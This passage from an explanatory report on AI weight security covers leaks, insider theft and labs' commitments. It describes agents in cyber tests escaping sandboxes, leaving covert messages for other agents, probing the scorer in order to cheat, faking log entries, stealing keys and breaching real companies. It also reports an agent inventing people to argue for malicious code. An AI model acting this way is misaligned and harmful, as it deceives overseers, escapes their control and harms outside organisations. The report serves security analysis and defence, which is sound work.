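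The second leak involved the French company Mistral. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model named "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. He said the copy was compressed and watermarked.

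The compressed file was good enough for strangers to recognise whose model it was, which supports the argument that labs should set egress limits based on the size of the smallest useful copy. The watermark didn't prevent the upload. It may have helped Mistral trace the leak to a particular customer, though Mensch didn't say whether it had. Mistral's own security no longer protected the file once it was on a customer's machines, where the customer's employees could copy it.

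Neither file was a helpful-only version of a leading commercial model, and neither theft required breaking into the developer's servers. The two cases are mainly a reason not to send the weights of safeguard-reduced models to outside testers when query access, which the developer can revoke, would be enough.

### Employees who took trade secrets

The clearest criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. His work gave him access to confidential information about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its AI models. According to US prosecutors, he uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. During that time he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company, and he later founded another.

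He copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which got around Google's monitoring. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the entrance to a US office so that he appeared to be there. Google noticed further uploads in December 2023 and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had kept nothing confidential. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company, and searched its network records for earlier uploads. The FBI arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

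Ding took designs and technical documents rather than model weights, but the case is relevant to collections of attacks because they are also text. Software that blocks the copying of a known file may miss the same text in a new file. The badge incident also shows a weakness in two-party control, because a colleague who thinks he is doing a favour may approve a request without asking what it is for.

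xAI caught a suspected theft faster. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, alleging that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. He had sold about $7 million of xAI shares around the same time. The company said it discovered the copying on 11 August, when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted taking files at a meeting a few days later. It also accused him of renaming files and deleting his browser history to hide what he had done. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor.

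These were xAI's allegations in a lawsuit, so they carry less weight than the jury's findings in Ding's case. If they are accurate, xAI detected the copying from its logs in under three weeks. That was soon enough for a court to limit how Li could use what he had taken to a rival, but it would be too slow to contain a stolen working exploit.

Departing employees are an obvious group to watch, since both men arranged their next jobs while they still had access. A lab could end an employee's access to helpful-only models as soon as they resign and review their recent queries. This wouldn't catch someone who hides their plans to leave, as Ding did for months, so the lab would also have to review the queries of employees who haven't resigned.

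### No confirmed theft of closed weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by an international group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of closed weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model don't contradict this if "closed" means weights that the developer keeps to itself. Mistral's is a borderline case because some customers had the files before the leak, although the public couldn't download them.

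The statement still appears to hold a year later. The Mythos group used the model through a vendor, the suspicions about China also concern access and remain unconfirmed, and Anthropic says the October intruders didn't reach its weights. None of these is a confirmed theft of a closed model, whether or not the model refuses harmful requests.

How reassuring it is that no theft of model weights is publicly known depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. For example, if there had been five thefts and each independently had a one in ten chance of coming to light, the chance that none was publicly known would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. An empty record would then be weak evidence that no weights had been stolen. If nine thefts in ten came to light, an empty record would make even one theft unlikely. Nobody knows the true chance, but it is probably low for a theft by a skilled state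 that wants to use the model secretly.

The known cases came to light in ways that a careful spy would avoid. Leakers posted LLaMA and Mistral's model online for anyone to download. A person involved in the Mythos access talked to a reporter. Ding promoted his company to investors. The researchers who got into Anthropic's business systems reported it to Anthropic.

Companies may also keep known intrusions to themselves. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, which learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. The hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives believed the person had no ties to a foreign government, so they didn't inform the FBI. California's law defines reportable theft narrowly, so it wouldn't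 necessarily make companies disclose intrusions involving model weights.

The cases show that a contractor's login, a key left in public code, a customer's copy of the weights and an engineer's laptop can each lead to a leak or misuse, but not how often each one does. Estimating that would require labs to publish how many people have access and how many violations they find, including those that end in a warning or a dismissal. Misuse of a helpful-only model is especially likely to stay hidden, since the only trace may be in the lab's own logs.

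## OpenAI's July 2026 incident with safeguard-reduced models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production servers. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools.) Six days later, agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers, inside OpenAI. Nobody had told the agents to attack either company, and OpenAI reported no theft of model weights. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs as early as May. The weaknesses that let the agents out would also have helped a person who wanted to misuse the models.

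### The test and the models

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn software flaws into break-ins. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could reach the internet.

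Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

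In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described all the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". METR's understanding was that neither model was helpful-only, although OpenAI's phrase could suggest otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol was the public model with its cyber classifiers turned off.

### Warning signs from May to early July

OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login to Artifactory, a package service. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could communicate. By 26 May, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet.

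According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The people who led OpenAI's response to security incidents in July did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared login and a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators of the service, and created their own accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Network scanning may have looked normal for a test that involves breaking into things.

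The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone or something had taken over the service. Over the next two days they rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator access.

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. The repairs had closed one known hole, but agents could still reach a complicated service that was connected to the outside world. That service also accepted some requests without a login, and the agents used these to set up a new message board. Rebuilding Artifactory had wiped the old messages but could not undo what the internal model had already learned. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model while the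 first board and the unintended internet access were available.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

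The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already calculate the flags, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

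On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents joined in. They took passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories.

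Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later, without knowing whose model was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and said it had found no tampering with the public models on its site.

### Detection and response at OpenAI

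The agents had also kept attacking OpenAI. On 13 July they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' logins and sent a copy to an outside site. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material left over from the earlier attack in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Around 16:00 they took over one of the machines running Artifactory and from there gained administrator access to the cluster. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. A tool that could halt every ExploitGym run at once might have prevented the worst of the damage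 to OpenAI's own network, because much of that damage happened after the alert.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the next day. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads using models from the internal model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it.

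OpenAI then moved the model files to restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. When METR's team asked to query the model, it was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. However, OpenAI did not find and shut down one little-used checkpoint (a saved version of a model from the same family) until 29 July. RAND had warned about forgotten copies like this. A model is hard to quarantine quickly without an up-to-date list of where every version is.

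OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still paused on 26 August. OpenAI has since announced lasting changes to monitoring, network access and the storage of weights.

The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is stronger than the evidence for what happened inside OpenAI. Hugging Face and METR examined the first attack separately. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the security damage or the company's response, and METR's review stopped at 13 July. The account of 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. The compromised cluster supported the agents' virtual machines, and OpenAI has not reported that any weights were stored there.

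### Why the safeguards were missing

OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers because they would have blocked the exploits that ExploitGym requires. OpenAI later checked and found that the classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers on ExploitGym.

That reason does not apply to reasoning monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and actions and alert staff to signs of trouble without changing what the model can do. OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

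That estimate calls for caution for two reasons. First, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour. Second, a page helps only if somebody acts on it, and two weeks before the breach, responders traced an alert to the right test but let the run continue.

The models also lacked the instructions that OpenAI gives its public products. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reported that this rate "can drop" more than 100-fold with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), compared with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. That wording suggests a best case rather than an average. OpenAI's technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage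 and to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another.

If the result holds up, labs could make cyber tests much safer without turning the classifiers back on. They would need to check that the extra instructions didn't also lower the models' scores. Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough when a lab launches tens of thousands of agents, because one agent can start a message board that hundreds of others join.

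The improvement depends on the model following its instructions, so it offers little protection against a malicious insider who can write the system prompt. The insider could leave out the instruction to stay within bounds or replace it with an order to attack.

### The same weaknesses in human hands

Before July, an employee with permission to run cyber evaluations in OpenAI's research environment would have had a model that could break into real companies and a route to those companies through Artifactory. The agents found that route while trying to pass a test. An employee could have asked the model to find it, even without the skill to find it themselves.

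The shared login would have made it harder to identify the person responsible. When many workloads use one login, investigators can't tell from the service's records which workload made a request, and have to work it out from other logs. A separate, short-lived login for each run, tied to the name of whoever started it, would help against both a misbehaving model and a dishonest employee.

An employee could also hide a real attack inside an evaluation. On 27 June, responders saw hostile activity, traced it to a cyber evaluation and let it continue. They might have done the same with a disguised attack. To tell such an attack from a legitimate test, a lab would have to list each test's permitted targets in advance and treat activity against any other target as an incident, whatever the explanation.

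The agents also showed how a model could help someone cover their tracks. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had successfully faked some entries, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were small experiments, and the agents did not try to hide their reasoning. But a person could deliberately ask a model to do the same. Labs therefore need to keep a second record that neither the user nor the model can change.

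Information moved slowly between OpenAI's teams. The agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and OpenAI did not start shutting the tests down until 19 July, 54 days later. An insider would have needed far less time to steal one working exploit. An egress limit would not have stopped the theft of the signing key either, because the key was so small.

The agents' attack didn't test how well OpenAI screens its staff or controls requests to copy weights. It also doesn't show how likely an employee is to misuse these models.

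The investigation gave more people access to safeguard-reduced models. OpenAI's cyber classifiers got in the way when METR's team tried to analyse the attack, so OpenAI gave the team GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, as well as what METR calls a "rail-free" version. Hugging Face's staff had the same trouble with commercial models and switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. Defenders need such access most in an emergency, when a lab has the least time to check who is asking. A lab could prepare by vetting some incident responders in advance.

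### Similar incidents at other labs and testers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. The models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but they had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions.

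The Claude models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because a misconfiguration had left it connected. The environment belonged to Irregular, the outside security testing company. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that it had no internet access, so Claude at first treated real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real, whereas a newer internal model stopped when it realised that its own target was real.

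Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Irregular was also the supplier involved in incidents at other companies. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test, again because the fictional target had the same name as the real site. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service.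 Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, and not a sandbox escape.

Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was one of the last big labs without such a disclosure. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models took no information. One testing company's mistakes thus exposed outsiders to models from four developers. Even if a lab secures its own network, it still depends on the security of everyone it gives safeguard-reduced access to.

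The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

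AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour and cut off internal access to the most capable models. That was much faster than OpenAI's response to its first alert, although AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Shared identities were a problem here too, as GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

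In most of these cases, someone decided to run a capable model with fewer safeguards before anyone had checked that the test environment could contain it. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the incident with the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model. The senator's concerns included how Meta authorises reduced guardrails during tests.

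## What labs say about protecting the weights

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have all published commitments to protect their model weights from theft. The commitments generally tie protection to a model's capabilities and have no separate rule for helpful-only versions, which don't refuse requests. Readers usually have to infer that a helpful-only version should get at least as much protection as the ordinary model, because it is at least as capable.

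The labs are describing their own work, mostly without outside confirmation. They want regulators and customers to trust them, and they have good reasons to leave out details that would help a thief. Some of the controls were already in use when a lab described them, while others were plans, or promises that apply only if a future model proves dangerous enough.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. It could no longer rule out that the model needed the standard, though it hadn't established this. ASL-3 covers both misuse of the product and theft of the weights. In the accompanying report, Anthropic described some of its more than 100 new security controls. It had planned them around six routes of attack, which a thief might use in sequence.

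| Route | Example | Measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' devices | Phishing for a password or stealing a laptop | Lists of approved software, monitoring of devices |
| Suppliers | Tampering with a software library | Scanning of outside code, reviewed and signed code changes |
| Physical attack | Breaking into an office or coercing an employee | Layered office security, rules for guests |
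| Cloud servers and services | Finding a misconfigured server | Restricted storage locations, security review of infrastructure changes |
| Extra permissions | Expanding a login that has limited access | Access by job role, two-party control |
| Moving data out | Sending the weights over the network | Egress limits, alerts for unusual activity |

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the access expires automatically after a limited time. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still need the second person's approval. Anthropic didn't publish how long access lasts, how many people can request or approve it, or how often approvers turn requests down.

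To judge a request properly, the approver needs to know which version of the model it covers. Testing dangerous capabilities is a routine reason to open a helpful-only model's files, so an approver who checks only whether the reason sounds normal would also approve a dishonest request that gave that reason.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and gave no figures. It expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to take the weights before anyone noticed, which implies they weren't that low in May 2025. Setting the limits also made the company find out what data was leaving its systems. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that.

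The other controls are more common across the software industry. Company devices run only approved programs, which Anthropic said blocks less sophisticated malware. In code repositories that hold weights or security systems, designated teams own the critical parts, and some changes need additional reviews. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit a change under someone else's name. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but it gives a model some influence over the code that protects its own weights, so Anthropic must correctly identify which files are sensitive.

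Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Anthropic's log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to use fake model weights as bait, but the 2025 report doesn't specify what the decoys are. A fake file labelled as a helpful-only model would be an easy way to catch an insider looking for a real one.

When the report came out, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% that the company's standard anticipated. The percentage measures effort and doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal.

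Outside auditors reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic also holds several general security certifications and hires specialists to attack its systems. These are better evidence than the company's word alone, but Anthropic didn't publish what the auditors found. Certifications mostly establish that a company has sound security processes and follows them, not that it could stop a skilled criminal group from stealing its weights.

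Anthropic acknowledged that some controls still had exceptions and workarounds, and listed reducing these among its next steps, but it didn't say where they were. If researchers had exceptions to let them work faster with experimental models, the helpful-only versions could be among the company's least protected files.

### Whether ASL-3 covers helpful-only models

The ASL-3 security standard covers model weights, but it does not commit Anthropic to protecting collections of jailbreaks or exploit code. Anthropic says its wider security programme also protects customer data and other intellectual property.

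The ASL-3 standard should cover helpful-only weights, although it doesn't name them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy behind ASL-3, required the company to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, on the grounds that testers should assume jailbreaks and weight theft are possible. Anthropic therefore needed a helpful-only version or something close to it.

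The same policy allowed Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model above a danger threshold only with ASL-3 safeguards. The word "store" extends the rule to models that never leave the company. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it could use an equivalent temporary measure, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network with no other purpose. If that failed too, it would delete the weights. Together, the two rules are good reason to think that a helpful-only version of Opus 4 needed ASL-3 security.

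### The dispute over insiders

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

Since "sophisticated" refers to access rather than skill, even an ordinary researcher who can request temporary access to the systems that process weights is outside the standard. Anthropic uses two-party control to defend against these people, but doesn't promise that it is good enough.

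The policy also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that testing should confirm the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. That reasoning is plausible for a government with its own weapons scientists, but it doesn't work for a disgruntled engineer, who could gain a great deal from a model's help with biology. The policy gives no separate reason for excluding such a person. Anthropic said when it activated ASL-3 that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

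The new footnote also left it unclear whether people at other companies can count as insiders. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. One critic argued in an online exchange that an executive at one of these companies could send an espionage team to take the weights from machines in the company's data centre. The team wouldn't be working for a state and wouldn't need a novel attack. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, so the critic concluded that Anthropic had promised to stop such a team but probably couldn't.

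The argument fails if the cloud companies' staff count as sophisticated insiders, because the policy then excludes them. The critic found this reading unnatural. The policy attaches the footnote to the words "internal employees" and deals with partners' premises in a separate requirement. The critic estimated that a definition covering partners would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that most readers would expect.

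An Anthropic employee replied that it was natural to group everyone with authorised access together, whoever employed them, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. The employee had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights, and didn't know why the policy referred instead to systems that process the weights. On that understanding, the standard still covers a data-centre technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to open the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, but hadn't been involved in all the details of vetting partners' security.

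This answer settled part of the argument about wording, but if technicians and most managers at the cloud companies are covered, Anthropic's controls have to stop them. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which give Amazon's staff no way to log in and read a customer's data, and which an outside security firm had reviewed. The critic answered that these servers wouldn't stop a competent team with unlimited physical access to the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues support this objection, noting that commercial chip makers don't claim to protect against physical attacks. But a team would still have to open machines in a guarded building without any honest colleague reporting it.

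The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought even that was far too high, because executives could go to prison and the company could lose far more than it gained. The Anthropic employee was more worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and argued that security against most opportunistic attackers was what models of that ability needed.

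The critic has the better case on the wording, because a definition based on access to machines could exclude far more people than one based on permission to open the weights, and outsiders can't rely much on a promise if they can't tell whom it covers. The employee's reply about the risk is more convincing for an ordinary model than for a helpful-only one, where a dishonest insider could be the kind of person the employee was worried about. Anthropic can reduce the problem for helpful-only models by keeping them out of most partners' data centres, since a few testers don't need worldwide capacity.

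### Anthropic's policy and risk reports in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasons that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace.

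In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, though individual controls may change. The policy also includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had launched these by April, but they won't protect any weights until they produce something the company can use.

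The industry recommendations are much stricter and come closer to what safeguard-reduced models need. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also thinks that even the insiders with the most access shouldn't be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe, and it specifically mentions "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", a description that fits safeguard-reduced models. The restrictions would apply to everyone up to the chief executive, which would also help against a senior insider seeking power. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so they don't describe how it protects such models now.

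The new policy also requires regular risk reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic named ten important controls, most of which had appeared in some form in the 2025 report. It did add some detail:

- People using privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.
- Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid, so a stolen login is much less useful.
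- Cloud rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area. This should prevent some forgotten copies, but not extra copies inside the area.

The report no longer called the egress limits preliminary. It described them as making theft "more time-consuming and detectable" but again gave no figures. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope, and the definition still referred to systems that process weights, the wording that had caused the dispute. Anthropic said defending against these insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment than it had made so far.

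A second report, published in August, listed ten controls of the same kinds and kept the same exclusions, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account written for security professionals. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. It also removed its caveats to six of the ten controls from the public version, without indicating which six. There may be good security reasons for that, but it means outsiders can't tell whether, say, two-party control has important gaps.

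Anthropic gave three reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Attackers' abilities are growing faster than its defences as AI improves. And as Anthropic makes its public product harder to misuse or copy, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The third reason suggests that labs should strengthen weight security as they strengthen production safeguards.

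The August report also covers the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April. Anthropic concluded that they hadn't reached any weights. That is consistent with the weight controls working, but the incident was a weak test of them because nobody has reported that the contractors tried to take the weights.

### Reduced-refusal versions in Anthropic's inventory

Anthropic's February risk report is unusual in mentioning a model version that refuses less. It assesses a version of Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals", but the purpose is to judge whether the model might sabotage Anthropic's work. The appendix on weight security refers only to "ASL-3 model weights" in general and describes no extra protection for this version.

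The inventory also describes Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic trains for national security work. These models refuse fewer requests that may be relevant to that work, and the most capable one was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They run on Amazon's cloud services for secret and top-secret material, and users need at least a Secret clearance. Anthropic imposed these access rules because of the customer's work, not because the models refuse less.

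A third entry covers all models that Anthropic uses only internally, including those that write training data. Attack generators would presumably belong here. Anthropic wrote that none of these models was more capable than Opus 4.6. That can't have stayed true for long, because Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February. By August, Anthropic was describing a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so an inventory published every few months can't stay current.

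### OpenAI

OpenAI's main policy on dangerous capabilities is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as biology or hacking needs a matching level of security, including measures such as giving staff only the access they need and commissioning independent audits. A model at "Critical", the level above, needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI said it would halt development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards and security controls. The security requirements depend on the model's capability, and there are no separate ones for versions that refuse less.

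In a June 2024 post about its research systems, OpenAI described some controls already in use. More than one person had to approve access to stored weights, staff could reach the storage only through a private connection, and research computers could connect only to approved internet addresses. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks for some rooms and moved some of its technology to offline computers.

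Unlike an egress limit, a list of approved addresses doesn't cap how much data can leave. A service on the list can also provide a way around it, as in 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory.

OpenAI then applied the Critical part of its framework for the first time, to Astra, the model that became GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, which means some of that work had been going on under weaker controls.

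By 3 September, the day it released the model, OpenAI was saying it had done some of this. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption among the steps the company had taken to secure its work on "Astra and similar models". The overview doesn't give the share of checkpoints encrypted or identify who controls the keys.

Encryption is a basic measure that RAND expects even at SL1, and it doesn't stop a thief who also has the key. OpenAI began replacing encryption keys after the July attack, so it was already encrypting at least some weights. The new measure probably extends encryption to more of the intermediate checkpoints that researchers save. That would be worthwhile, since OpenAI overlooked one for several days in July.

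OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger runs for longer, restarted a big one on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. These delays are the best evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, and they are more convincing than a list of controls because delays like these are expensive. However, they were mainly a response to a model getting out, and better isolation helps against theft only if it also covers the places where the weights are stored.

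OpenAI says little about theft in its account of Astra's risks. It names two routes to severe harm, malicious use and the model acting without authorisation. Its main protections against malicious users are trained refusals, classifiers, and account monitoring, but a thief running a stolen copy would face only the refusals. None of the three posts defines the security standard that a Critical model must meet.

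The new controls apply to "higher-capability models and associated activities", so they should cover a helpful-only version of Astra. It is less clear whether they cover smaller attack generators, which could be far less capable than Astra and still produce jailbreaks that work on it. OpenAI writes that it tested Astra with automated red-teaming by its "latest internal red-teaming attackers", but it doesn't describe how it protects them.

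OpenAI also said it planned to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for high-risk work, but a partner can ignore a recommendation. After the incidents at Irregular, it would be safer to make the controls a condition of receiving a model with reduced safeguards.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities to recommended levels of security. The first version, from May 2024, had a scale of its own, running from ordinary company security to measures such as specially hardened computers for developers. Since February 2025 the framework has used RAND's levels. In the September 2025 version, Google recommended the following:

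| What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, severe cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | About SL2 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | About SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of an AI research team | About SL4 |

SL2, which does not cover insiders, is a low level of security for a helpful-only model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Google's framework calls for more protection for models that can do AI research, presumably because a rival or a hostile state could use a stolen one to build further models. If a model that can help make weapons were stolen, the more likely danger would be its use by a small group that needs expert help.

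The levels are recommended minimums for all leading developers, and Google argues that strict security at one company does much less good if others don't match it. Because they are minimums, they don't show how well Google protects Gemini in practice. Google has long defended its systems against state hackers and may well exceed SL2. It has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which goes further than SL2 by requiring protection against insiders.

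The framework doesn't list helpful-only models or attack generators as assets with their own security level. The September 2025 version extended some reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research. A powerful internal model could therefore be reviewed before its release, but the review would again depend on what the model can do.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

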